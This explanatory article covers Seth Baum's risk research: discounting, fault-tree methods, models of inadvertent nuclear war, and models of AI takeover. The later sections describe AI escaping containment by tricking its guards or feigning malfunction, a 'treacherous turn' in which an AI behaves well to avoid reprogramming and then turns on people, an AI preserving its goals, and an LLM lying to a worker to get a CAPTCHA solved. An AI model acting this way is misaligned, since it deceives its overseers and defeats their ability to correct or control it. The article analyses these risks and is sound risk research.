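# Seth Baum on global catastrophic risk and AI

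## Who Seth Baum is and how GCRI defines and measures catastrophe

Seth Baum (born 1980) is a risk researcher in New York City who studies events that could seriously damage or destroy human civilization worldwide, especially nuclear war and artificial intelligence. In 2011 he founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) with Tony Barrett, another risk analyst, and he is its executive director. On his website's *Bio* page, Baum describes GCRI as a nonprofit think tank that analyses extreme global risks and develops solutions to them.

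Researchers can't estimate the probability of a global catastrophe by counting past cases, as a car insurer does with crashes, because there are too few. Humanity has never gone extinct, and states have used nuclear weapons in only one war. GCRI therefore borrows a method from engineering, where analysts have long estimated the chance of rare accidents by breaking them into smaller events that people know more about.

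### Training and the founding of GCRI

Baum began as an engineer. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists bachelor's degrees in optics and applied mathematics from the University of Rochester and a master's in electrical engineering from Northeastern University, with a thesis on software for simulating electromagnetic waves. He then moved to geography and finished a PhD at Pennsylvania State University in 2012. His dissertation, *Discounting Across Space and Time in Climate Change Assessment*, dealt with discounting, which matters a good deal for his later work.

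Discounting means giving less weight to a benefit or harm because it is further away, usually in time. At a discount rate *r* per year, a harm *t* years from now counts 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* as much as the same harm today. A harm a century away keeps about 37% of its weight at a 1% rate and about 5% at a 3% rate. Two economists who agree on every fact about the climate but use these different rates can therefore differ sevenfold on how much it is worth paying now to prevent the same damage in a hundred years. Baum published on the choice of rate in 2009, and by 2010 he was giving conference talks that applied discounting to global catastrophes as well as climate policy. He then did postdoctoral work at Columbia University's Center for Research on Environmental Decisions, which is in the psychology department.

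Baum and Barrett met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association. In March 2015, Baum (2015) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He said that he and Barrett had not joined an existing institute because they saw none able to work across all the global risks with rigorous methods of risk analysis and risk management. He called Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (since closed) more philosophical than GCRI, and said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did technical AI research, which GCRI did not. He saw closer parallels with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where he later became a research affiliate and then a member of the advisory board.

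At that point GCRI had no office, and Baum was its only full-time staff member. Some people did paid part-time work, and others contributed from jobs elsewhere, such as university faculty positions. Baum said his biggest mistake was the institute's early habit of taking on an unfocused mix of projects. GCRI had just reorganised itself around integrated assessment, its project of studying all the global catastrophic risks in one framework. Its annual advising programme has since supported more than 300 students and professionals over seven years. Around 2026, Baum's research turned towards political science, particularly ways to strengthen democracy in the United States while also reducing catastrophic risk.

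### Who has paid for the work

The grants listed in Baum's CV total about $1.81 million between 2011 and 2024. They give a fair picture of GCRI's finances, although he warns that the list covers only major items.

| Funder | Years | Listed total | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation | 2017–2022 | $975,000 | AI projects |
| Jaan Tallinn, in 2020 with Jed McCaleb, via the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2020–2024 | $450,000 | No project named |
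| US Department of Homeland Security | 2013–2016 | $185,000 | Emerging technologies; computer authentication failures |
| Future of Life Institute, with Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy | 2015 | $100,000 | Safe development of artificial superintelligence |
| Global Challenges Foundation | 2014–2015 | $58,000 | Nuclear war assessment; risk reports |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2018 | $25,000 | No project named |
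| Skoll Global Threats Fund; Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | 2011–2012 | $17,058 | Climate research survey; general donation |

More than half of the listed money came from one foundation, and all six of that foundation's grants were for work on AI. Only one grant mentions nuclear war by name, and its $55,000 also covered a quarterly report on global risks. No listed grant mentions by name the integrated assessment, which Baum regarded as GCRI's core project. In 2015 he had already complained that most institutional funders ran programmes on only one risk at a time, so GCRI had to assemble its cross-risk work from other projects. He thought up to about $1 million a year would suit GCRI for the time being. The highest annual total on the list is $457,000, in 2021.

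### The Singularity 1 on 1 interview

Baum reportedly gave an interview on Nikola Danaylov's podcast *Singularity 1 on 1*, now *Singularity.FM*, but no title in the show's numbered list, which ran from episode 1 to 333 by mid-2026, names him. Neither he nor GCRI appears in the index of posts that the podcast's home site published in July 2026 (Singularity Weblog, 2026). A recording may have been deleted or left unlisted, but Baum's views are on record elsewhere, in his papers and commentaries, the 2015 forum session, and an interview on another podcast, *AI and You*.

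### What counts as a global catastrophe

GCRI defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events big enough to "significantly harm or even destroy human civilization" at the global scale. The wording comes from CSER's announcement of Baum's 2017 talk at Cambridge, *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*. The announcement singles out catastrophes that could alter civilization's long-term trajectory, its course over centuries and beyond.

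The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. When a forum user asked Baum whether he worried about any global catastrophic risk that would not kill many people, he named totalitarianism. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might leave the population intact and still ruin its future. He also named toxic chemicals as a candidate, though he doubted that the harm was large enough.

Existential risk is a related but narrower term for the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Suppose a pandemic kills a third of the world's population and brings down most governments, but civilization fully recovers within two centuries. That is a global catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but not an existential one. If the survivors never recover, it is both. In practice, GCRI focuses on something close to existential risk. Baum told the forum that there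 was "often some confusion" about this, and that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause "major permanent harm", which he called similar to some uses of "existential risk". His phrase may cover slightly more, since a loss can be major and permanent without being drastic.

Permanence carries so much weight because of Baum's view on discounting. In 2015, he held that a unit of intrinsic value (something good for its own sake, such as a person's wellbeing) counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs, so its discount rate is zero.

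Discounting future losses can change which of two disasters counts as worse. Suppose one disaster lowers the world's wellbeing by 10 units a year for 50 years, after which it returns to normal, and another lowers it by 1 unit a year for a million years. Without discounting, the total loss is 500 units for the temporary disaster and a million for the lasting one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the temporary disaster's total falls to about 257 units. The lasting one's falls to about 33, because losses beyond the first few centuries count for almost nothing.

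Anyone who rejects equal weighting therefore has little reason to accept GCRI's priorities in the form Baum gives them, though they may still fear nuclear war for the sake of people alive today. The argument also depends on the factual premises that humanity has a long future to lose and that the harm would last. The second premise is hard to establish for anything short of extinction, because it depends on whether the survivors of a collapse could rebuild. Baum himself described society's capacity to withstand and recover from such disasters as an understudied part of the field.

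Baum conceded that another activity would have an equal claim on people's effort if it offered permanent gains as large as the permanent losses at stake in a catastrophe. When a forum user asked why he did not expect many such gains, he replied that some were possible, but that there seemed to be significantly more opportunities to avoid permanent losses. He offered no figures for this judgement. He answered the worry that this outlook neglects the poor by saying that concern for the poor is itself a reason to prevent catastrophe, since a catastrophe would undo the work done on their behalf.

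### Risk as probability and severity

Risk analysts usually describe a risk by the probability that an event happens within some period and its severity if it does. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. An event with a 10% chance of happening this century that would kill one million people has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. An event with a 0.1% chance that would kill one billion has an expected toll of one million. The second event's expected toll is ten times higher even though it is a hundred times less likely, which is why researchers who study extreme events spend so much time on improbable ones.

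The severity of a global catastrophe is hard to estimate because the effects may last a very long time, and its probability is hard to estimate because there is little or no record of past cases to count. When asked in 2015 for his probability distribution over when a global catastrophe might occur, Baum said he had no confident estimates for specific probabilities.

### How a fault tree works

A fault tree helps analysts estimate the probability of an event when nobody can estimate it directly. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top of a diagram and the conditions that would cause it underneath, then breaks down each condition in the same way until the lowest ones are specific enough to estimate. The levels connect through AND gates, where every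 condition below must hold for the event above to occur, and OR gates, where any one of them is enough.

Consider a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus, and let the top event be an escape of the virus within ten years. All the numbers are invented. The virus can escape through the air if a seal fails and the backup filter fails as well, which makes an AND gate. The seal has a 20% chance of failing. If it does, the filter has a 50% chance of failing too. The probability that both fail is

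P(seal and filter) = P(seal) × P(filter, given seal) = 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%.

The words "given seal" matter because a power cut might disable both devices, making the filter much more likely to fail when the seal has already failed. If the filter has only a 5% chance of failing when the seal holds, its overall chance of failure is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 14%. An analyst who made the common mistake of treating linked safeguards as independent would multiply 20% by 14% and get 2.8% for the route through the air, less than a third of the right answer.

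The virus can also leave with an infected worker, which has a 5% chance and, for simplicity, no connection with the failure of the equipment. Either route is enough for an escape, so they meet at an OR gate. The easiest way to combine them is to work out the chance that neither happens and subtract it from one:

P(escape) = 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) = 1 − 0.855 = 0.145, or 14.5%.

Simple addition would give 15%, which double-counts the 0.5% chance that both routes occur. The same rule converts a yearly probability into one for a longer period. An event with a 1% chance each year, independent from year to year, has about a 39% chance of happening at least once in 50 years.

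The tree also helps compare remedies. If the laboratory gives the filter its own power supply, halving its conditional chance of failure to 25%, the risk from the route through the air drops to 5% and the total to 9.75%. Perfect screening of the staff would remove the second route and leave a total of 10%. Halving the filter's chance of failure therefore lowers the total slightly more than eliminating the second route, which is not obvious from the diagram without the calculation.

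The result is no more certain than the numbers that go into it. Those numbers come from records of similar events where any exist, and otherwise from expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists about their estimates. If the experts can say only that the seal's chance of failure is between 10% and 30%, and the filter's conditional chance is between 25% and 75%, the total ranges from about 7% to about 26%. The result can also be wrong because the tree omits a route. This tree doesn't include theft of the virus, so the 14.5% excludes that risk, however carefully the analyst has estimated everything else.

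The tree also ends at the virus's escape. How many people the virus then infects is a question of severity, which needs a separate model. GCRI divides its work on nuclear war in the same way. Baum and Barrett wrote one paper in 2018, with Robert de Neufville, on the probability of nuclear war, and another on its impacts.

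## Nuclear war: how likely it is, how bad it would be and how to make it safer

GCRI's most detailed calculation of a nuclear risk deals with inadvertent nuclear war, which begins when a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and launches what it takes to be a counterattack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often false alarms might start such a war between the United States and Russia. The estimate covers only part of the risk of nuclear war because it leaves out deliberate first strikes and accidental or unauthorised launches.

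### From false alarm to launch

Both countries watch for missiles with satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and radar, which detects missiles in flight. The 2013 model follows the American procedure and assumes that Russia's is roughly equivalent. A warning from one sensor system opens a Missile Display Conference, in which operators check the data. If a second system confirms the warning, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If their confidence is high, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who must decide whether to launch before incoming warheads could disrupt a coordinated response.

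Between 1977 and 1983 the United States held 43 to 255 display conferences a year, the lowest level of alarm, but only two threat assessment conferences in some years and none in the others. In the online *Appendix and Supplement* to their paper, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report no known attack conference in the United States. They count one rough equivalent in Russia, in January 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a missile from a submarine and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. The US military stopped releasing alarm counts in the mid-1980s, so they assume in their model that the old rates still held in 2013.

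A crisis makes each alarm more dangerous. In calm periods, satellites and radar must both indicate an attack. The model assumes that in a crisis either one is enough, and that an alarm operators can't explain in time may also go to the leaders. Operators need about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and the chance that one is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5). In a crisis, an apparent launch from American soil gives Russian leaders about 16 minutes, and only 1% of alarms would still be unresolved by then. An apparent launch from a submarine near the coast gives them almost no time, so nearly all alarms would still be unresolved.

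Barrett and colleagues used a range of zero to 6% a year for the frequency of crises, with 2% as the most likely value. The 2% comes from counting the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as the only such crisis in 50 years, and the 6% allows for three. In their model, each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a leader who receives a convincing false alarm will launch, because no leader has ever done so. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updated on the cases they had. Under this rule, *n* cases without a launch give an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). The only case for calm periods was the 1995 incident, which gives an average of one in three. They had no cases for crises, so the average there stays at one in two. These values reflect a lack of data more than any knowledge of how presidents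 behave, and Barrett and colleagues accept that such wide distributions probably overstate some of the probabilities.

The same rule also sets the model's chance that a threat assessment leads to an attack conference, and here it has an odd effect. Thirty harmless assessments give an average chance of 1 in 32, and sixty give 1 in 62. A country with half as many assessments therefore gets almost twice the estimated danger per assessment, which cancels much of the benefit of having fewer.

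### The estimates and how far to trust them

The model ran 10,000 times, each time drawing its inputs at random from the assumed ranges. The base case allows a mistaken launch at any time. A second version assumes that leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis. The annual probabilities in the June 2013 preprint are as follows.

| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
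|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far away | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Crises account for about half of the base-case risk, although they take up only about 14 hours a year at the average values above. Dividing the mean risk from crises (1% a year) by their mean frequency (about 2.7% a year) gives roughly a one-in-three chance that a crisis ends in a mistaken launch. This high figure follows largely from the coin-flip assumption about leaders.

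The historical record is too short to test the result well. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war, from 1975 to 2012, would justify rejecting only a model whose best estimate was above about 8% a year. They also compared their median with the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate that nuclear deterrence fails at a rate of around 1% a year. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Hellman's figure covers every route to war and the 2013 paper borrowed his estimates of how often crises occur. The model could also underestimate the risk, since it omits many ways in which warning systems might fail.

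### From one year to a century

If nuclear wars occur at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) calculate that a rate of 0.01 per year gives a probability of 9.5% over a decade and 63% over a century. They offer these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. Applied to the base case's 90% range from 2013, the formula gives a probability ranging from 2% to more than 99.9% over a century.

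It also makes the doubtful assumptions that the rate never changes and that each year is independent of the last. The rate depends on tensions, leaders, weapons and policies, and some experts thought that the risk of war between NATO and Russia rose during the Ukraine crisis of 2013–2015. Disarmament would lower the rate, and a first nuclear war could change the world so much that the old rate no longer applied.

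The risk also tends to be similar from one year to the next, because a hostile relationship or a poor warning system can last for decades. Suppose the true annual probability is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal odds, and stays the same throughout the century. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one war is about 47%, compared with 63% if the annual probability were known to be 1%. The chance is lower because much of the risk in the 1.9% case comes from second and third wars, which don't make a first war more likely.

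Counting past wars doesn't give a better rate. One nuclear war in 72 years suggests a rate of 1 in 72 per year, but that war happened in 1945, when only one country had the bomb and it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The count also has a selection effect. If an earlier war had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count it, so the absence of such a war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

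### Fourteen routes to war and sixty incidents

Baum and colleagues widened the analysis from one type of war between two countries to every route they could identify between any nuclear-armed states. Their model has two main branches. In one, a state knows that it isn't under nuclear attack but strikes first because of some other threat. In the other, it wrongly believes that an attack has begun and "retaliates". The total rate is

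λ(war) = λ(threat) × P(strike, given threat) + λ(false belief) × P(strike, given false belief).

The branches divide into 14 scenarios, and the paper sorts 60 historical incidents among them, including the atomic bombings of 1945. Adding up its entries gives this distribution:

| Route | Scenarios | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional escalation of a war or crisis | 3 | 29 | Berlin crisis, 1961 |
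| Inadvertent escalation of a war or crisis | 3 | 5 | Soviet submarine B-59, 1962 |
| Nuclear explosion that is not an act of war | 4 | 11 | Bombs that fell near Goldsboro, North Carolina, 1961 |
| False alarm | 4 | 15 | Training tape in a US warning computer, 1979 |

Deterrence should work best against intentional escalation, because it relies on leaders who understand the consequences and choose to avoid them. The other 11 scenarios all involve some kind of mistake. The incident counts don't show which scenario is most dangerous. The United States is better documented than other countries, Baum and colleagues searched some categories more thoroughly than others, and the list includes incidents as different as failed attempts to obtain uranium and standoffs between superpowers.

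People often disagree about how close an incident came to war. During the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. It was carrying a nuclear torpedo, and in one account the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped his fellow officers from launching it. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov helped to calm the captain, but that the crew never came close to launching on purpose. Historians also disagree about the record as a whole. One group argued in 2014 that many incidents nearly led to war, and another scholar replied in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close.

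For this reason, Baum and colleagues did not estimate how close any incident came to war, or the rates and conditional probabilities in their model. They therefore gave no total probability of nuclear war and no ranking of policies by how much each would reduce it. They thought numbers at that stage would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. The 2013 paper gave figures for a narrower question, with very wide ranges.

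### How bad a nuclear war would be

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Impacts Of Nuclear War*, start from five effects of a nuclear explosion: heat, blast, ionising radiation, an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics, and people's perceptions of the event. They trace these effects through infrastructure and society to human lives, with links to other risks such as pandemics. In a GCRI newsletter, Baum called the secondary effects on infrastructure, the global economy and human psychology important but often overlooked. *Global Nuclear Effects* (2025), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports his point about the economy, warning that even a shock in a single country would probably set off failures across global trade, finance and supply chains.

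The model is a framework for calculating these impacts, which depend on the number of weapons, their explosive power and where they go off. GCRI's summary gives no death toll, and the companion paper on probability leaves quantifying the severity of nuclear war, and combining severity with probability, to later research. Until both are done, risk analysts can't calculate the expected harm from nuclear war.

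Nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop loss that smoke from burning cities would cause, is the largest uncertainty. If the soot rises above the weather, rain can't wash it out, so the damage lasts. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview of the research, most climate studies find abrupt cooling in both hemispheres that begins within weeks and is worst two to three years after the war.

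Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, disagree. Their 2018 paper, *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated the fires in detail and found that they produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, most of which never rose above about 12 kilometres. Significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. This is a serious challenge to earlier forecasts for a regional war, but a war between the United States and Russia could burn far more cities and produce far more soot.

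The human toll would be uncertain even if scientists agreed on a temperature forecast, because it also depends on harvests, trade, food stocks and whether governments hold together. Baum (2015) asks in *The Risk of Nuclear Winter* how severe the consequences would be, and his short answer is that "nobody knows". Ten years later, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) still found that neither the environmental effects nor the resulting harm to people could be precisely quantified. This is a large gap for GCRI, which cares most about permanent harm, because the severity of these effects could determine whether a nuclear war is a terrible but temporary disaster or the end of civilization.

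### Fewer mistakes or smaller arsenals

The 2013 paper tested two ways to prevent inadvertent war. In one, each country keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast, so that leaders have as much time to respond as they would with land-based missiles. This cuts the median risk by about two thirds in the base case if both countries do it, and by nearly half if only one does. In the other, suggested by Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, countries take their forces off alert part of the time without revealing when. If both do so half the time, the risk falls by about half.

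Either measure could create a new danger. A country that had promised to keep its submarines away could send them back for a surprise attack. If one side learned to detect the other's periods of low alert, it could attack during one. The model leaves out both possibilities, so the reductions it estimates are best cases.

Baum's 2015 proposal of "winter-safe deterrence" would make a nuclear war less severe. Nuclear states would keep arsenals too small to cause nuclear winter and would consider other weapons as deterrents. In *Publications*, the annotated list on his website, Baum argues that states should greatly change the weapons they rely on as deterrents because a nuclear war could become a global catastrophe.

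A weaker threat could make war more likely, but Baum's emphasis on permanent harm can still favour the proposal. Suppose, for illustration, that large arsenals carry a 1% annual chance of war, and that each war has a 20% chance of ending civilization permanently. Suppose also that small arsenals double the chance of war but reduce the chance of permanent collapse to 1% per war. The annual risk of permanent collapse would then fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. Someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today might well reject the proposal because it doubles the chance of war.

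Baum presented the idea in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* and, on 9 March 2015, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made threats. The idea sparked what he calls an extensive debate. The *Bulletin* held a roundtable, to which he contributed a piece on biological weapons on 20 March and another on interdisciplinary research on 2 April. In August, *Contemporary Security Policy* published his formal reply as part of a symposium. In its title, he defended the idea as "a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk".

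Biological weapons would be an especially problematic deterrent, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them and a contagious agent could spread far beyond its target and become a global catastrophe. Long-range conventional missiles avoid that problem, and Baum and colleagues later noted that such weapons might make states less ready to use nuclear ones. But a warning system may not be able to tell a conventional missile from a nuclear one in flight, which would add to the false alarms in the 2013 model. The proposal also needs a safe limit on arsenals, which is hard to set because of the dispute over soot.

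### Ukraine

Baum has written about nuclear risk in Ukraine since March 2014. His recent GCRI commentaries include *The nuclear war scenarios that lurk ahead in Ukraine* (4 April 2025) and *Ukraine and nuclear war, 2026* (28 February 2026). He published another on the Iran war and global catastrophic risk on 17 March 2026.

The earlier fighting in Ukraine was hard to classify in the 2018 model. Baum and colleagues wrote that it was mainly a proxy war for Russia and perhaps also a direct one, while for the United States it was mainly a crisis and perhaps also a proxy war. They noted Vladimir Putin's March 2015 statement that Russia had been ready to put nuclear weapons on alert over Crimea.

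Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the war in Ukraine has provided examples of both branches of the model. Bivens (2026), in *Ukraine and Our Wildly Reckless Flirtation With a Nuclear War*, writes that American intelligence intercepts in late 2022 showed that Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons rather than accept a rout, which would be intentional escalation. He also reports that Ukrainian drones, with American guidance, attacked the Russian early-warning radar stations at Armavir and Orsk in 2024. The supplement to the 2013 paper cites a study of Russian doctrine under which an attack on key parts of the warning system during a crisis could be grounds for a first strike. A damaged radar also leaves operators with less information to rule out a false alarm.

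The war is also a rough test of the 2013 estimates. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a 2016 follow-up, Barrett could still describe the United States and Russia as not actively threatening each other with war. Crises in the model last a month at most, and each carries roughly a one-in-three chance of a mistaken launch. By February 2026 the full-scale war had lasted four years, so if all of it had been that dangerous, a launch would almost certainly have happened. Either most of the war fell well short of a crisis like Cuba, or the model greatly overstates how readily leaders act on false alarms. The United States and Russia also no longer have any arms control agreements, as Bivens notes, and this change since 2013 points towards greater risk.

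## Superintelligence and language models: how an AI catastrophe could happen

The 2013 nuclear model could use counts of real false alarms. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more capable than humans across most kinds of thinking, has no such record because nobody has built it. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, still think a fault tree suits it, because the danger comes from people, technology and a chain of events, as in other technological disasters. Their model, ASI-PATH, sets out what would have to go wrong but gives no probabilities, because they thought estimating them properly would take much more research.

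### Six conditions for catastrophe

At the top of the tree, an ASI takes control from humanity and causes a major global catastrophe. For this to happen, the ASI must gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate the world completely, and it must then act unsafely. Each half depends on three conditions:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
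2. People build a "seed AI", the system that starts this process.
3. Containment fails, and the ASI gains its advantage.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

All six conditions must hold, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Some critics reject the first because they doubt that humans can build even human-level AI. Bostrom thinks the sixth is close to certain, since no one could threaten an ASI that could dominate the world. The AI could cause the catastrophe without malice. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that even the goal of playing good chess could be dangerous, because an ASI might take over the world's resources to play better.

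Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to an ASI is not in itself a catastrophe. If it is, the first three conditions are enough for a catastrophe, and the risk is higher.

Containment consists of two barriers. The first stops the AI from improving itself into a superintelligence. This is easier in a "soft" takeoff, which is slow enough for people to intervene, than in a "hard" one. The second barrier restrains an ASI that already exists, though the ASI might escape by tricking its guards or pretending to malfunction. Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about how the barriers combine. They first write that containment fails if either barrier fails, but then describe a case in which both fail. If each barrier had an independent 50% chance of failing, containment would have a 75% chance of failing on the first reading and 25% on the second. The second reading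 fits their definition of containment better, since either barrier alone would keep an ASI from gaining its advantage.

Barrett and Baum are openly unsure how to handle an AI's goals. Some researchers want designers to prove mathematically, before launch, that an AI's goals will stay the same as it improves itself. Others want trainers to shape the goals during takeoff through reward and punishment, much as parents raise a child, which is possible only if the takeoff is soft. Barrett and Baum list four protections that designers could build in beforehand: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and any other measure that helps. Nobody knows whether one of these would be enough or whether an AI needs all four, so the diagram has a gate marked "AND/OR?". Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of failing. If one is enough, the overall protection fails about 6% of the time.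 If all four are necessary, it fails about 94% of the time. Better estimates for the individual measures would help little until researchers know how many are needed.

### Where people could intervene

The model includes five interventions, each attached to the conditions it might change.

| Intervention | What it could prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards for ASI research | Dangerous projects, or projects without containment | Boards may misjudge risks and miss secret or foreign projects |
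| Support for safety research | Unsafe goals | Supporters must know which research lowers the risk |
| Enhancement of human abilities | Loss of control in a soft takeoff | The technology may come too late, and enhanced people could build an unsafe ASI |
| Confinement built into the AI | Escape | An ASI may find a way out that its designers missed |
| Enforcement by other AIs | Escape, or a rival AI's rise | The enforcing AIs must be both able and willing to act |

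A seed AI built early would run on weaker hardware, which would tend to make its takeoff slower and easier to contain, but its designers would have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe. The model therefore doesn't imply that delay is always safer.

### Bostrom and Goertzel in the model

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used the tree to study a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about conditions 3, 4 and 5. Baum and Goertzel had published a survey of experts together in 2011.

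On containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well to avoid being reprogrammed, then turns on people once it is strong. Goertzel replies that sustained deception is hard, so an AI of middling intelligence would give itself away, which Baum and colleagues call the "sordid stumble". People are more likely to contain the AI in time if its bad values are easy to spot early.

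People could try to make an AI's goals safe, but Bostrom argues that human values are complicated and that it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Goertzel draws on the researcher Kaj Sotala's reply that AI is getting better at learning complicated things. Baum and colleagues add that almost everyone has tolerable values while almost nobody could conquer the world, which suggests that good values are easier to achieve than the ability to conquer the world. They concede that this comparison may not apply to AI, which could think very differently from humans.

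Bostrom expects an AI to protect its existing goals rather than improve them, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve the original ones. Goertzel thinks nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values. This could save humanity from a badly designed AI, but it could also make a well-designed one worse, and Goertzel accepts that universal values might permit things people would find abhorrent.

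To isolate the dispute, Baum and colleagues set the other three probabilities to 1, which leaves

P(catastrophe) = P(containment fails) × P(humans fail to make goals safe) × P(AI does not make its own goals safe).

The result is the chance of catastrophe assuming that self-improving ASI is possible, somebody builds the seed AI, and nothing deters the ASI. The overall chance would be lower if any of these assumptions were uncertain.

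Each factor gets one value for Bostrom's view and another for Goertzel's, and weights express how much credit an observer gives each expert. Baum and colleagues did not rigorously justify these numbers, which they offered mainly for illustration and discussion. Their main finding is that differences between experts can greatly affect the estimated risk.

An observer's method of combining two experts' estimates can change the result even when the estimates are fixed. Suppose a pessimist gives each of three factors a probability of 0.9 and an optimist gives each 0.3. Multiplying the factors gives totals of 73% and 3%. An observer who trusts both experts equally would get 38% by averaging the totals, but 22% by averaging each factor before multiplying.

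The disagreement also affects how tightly to confine an AI. Baum and colleagues find that how strict confinement should be depends on how people's ability to judge an AI's values compares with their ability to give it good ones. This makes sense if confinement has a drawback, as Goertzel and a co-author suggested when they argued that connecting an AI to the world can sometimes make it safer. If strict confinement cut the chance of escape from 60% to 40% but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 50% to 80%, their product would rise from 30% to 32%.

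### What a language model would need to take over

In the early 2020s, concern spread from hypothetical AI systems to existing ones. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) examined large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Risk Analysis* published the final version in April 2025, but Baum finished the manuscript in July 2024, and most of his evidence concerns GPT-4 and models from around the same time or earlier.

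Baum drops superintelligence as a requirement because the danger depends on whether AI can take control, however intelligent it is. To the older scenario, in which one system rapidly gains power and conquers the world, he adds a gradual takeover that ASI-PATH was not built to cover. People hand more and more of the economy to many connected AI systems until they can't safely switch the systems off, and the systems eventually deprive humans of the resources they need to live.

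He then compares LLMs with seven characteristics that takeover might require. The first six, drawn from Bostrom's work, concern ability, and the seventh concerns goals. His simplified formula is

R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7),

where R is the risk, P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, and P_K is the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if it is able. He warns that the seven may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

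| Characteristic | Evidence Baum considered | His judgement |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Intelligence amplification | LLMs produced training data that improved their own maths and coding | Large gap: the gains were narrow, and industrial research drove most progress |
| C2. Strategizing | GPT-4 failed simple planning tasks | Poor, and probably the most important shortfall |
| C3. Social manipulation | An LLM got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision | Substantial promise, with limits such as made-up facts |
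| C4. Hacking | People used LLMs to find flaws and write attack code | Large gap between a tool and an independent attacker |
| C5. Technology research | LLMs assisted chemists; Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days | Large gap between assisting research and leading it |
| C6. Economic productivity | LLMs helped lower-skilled workers in particular | Substantial promise, but probably a limited contribution to takeover |
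| C7. Dangerous goals | LLMs are built to predict text, a goal that does not inherently need humans | Unresolved |

One of the planning tasks GPT-4 failed was simple. Researchers asked it for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. It answered "We need both to survive", which makes no sense reversed.

Baum concluded from such evidence that the probability of current LLMs being able to take over was low, "perhaps very low". He didn't put it at zero, because LLMs might have undiscovered abilities, theorists might be wrong about what takeover requires, and a model might be hiding its abilities.

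His treatment of goals is less reassuring. An LLM that only recognises patterns in text might never form a plan to seize resources, but then it probably couldn't take over. One that modelled the world well enough to take over might also infer that more resources would help it predict text. The two factors in his formula may therefore rise together, and an estimate of P_K from weak models could be far too low for strong ones. Baum (2026) later wrote on his home page that LLMs "fell short across all seven", a firmer verdict on goals than the paper's.

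### What the evidence of 2026 changes

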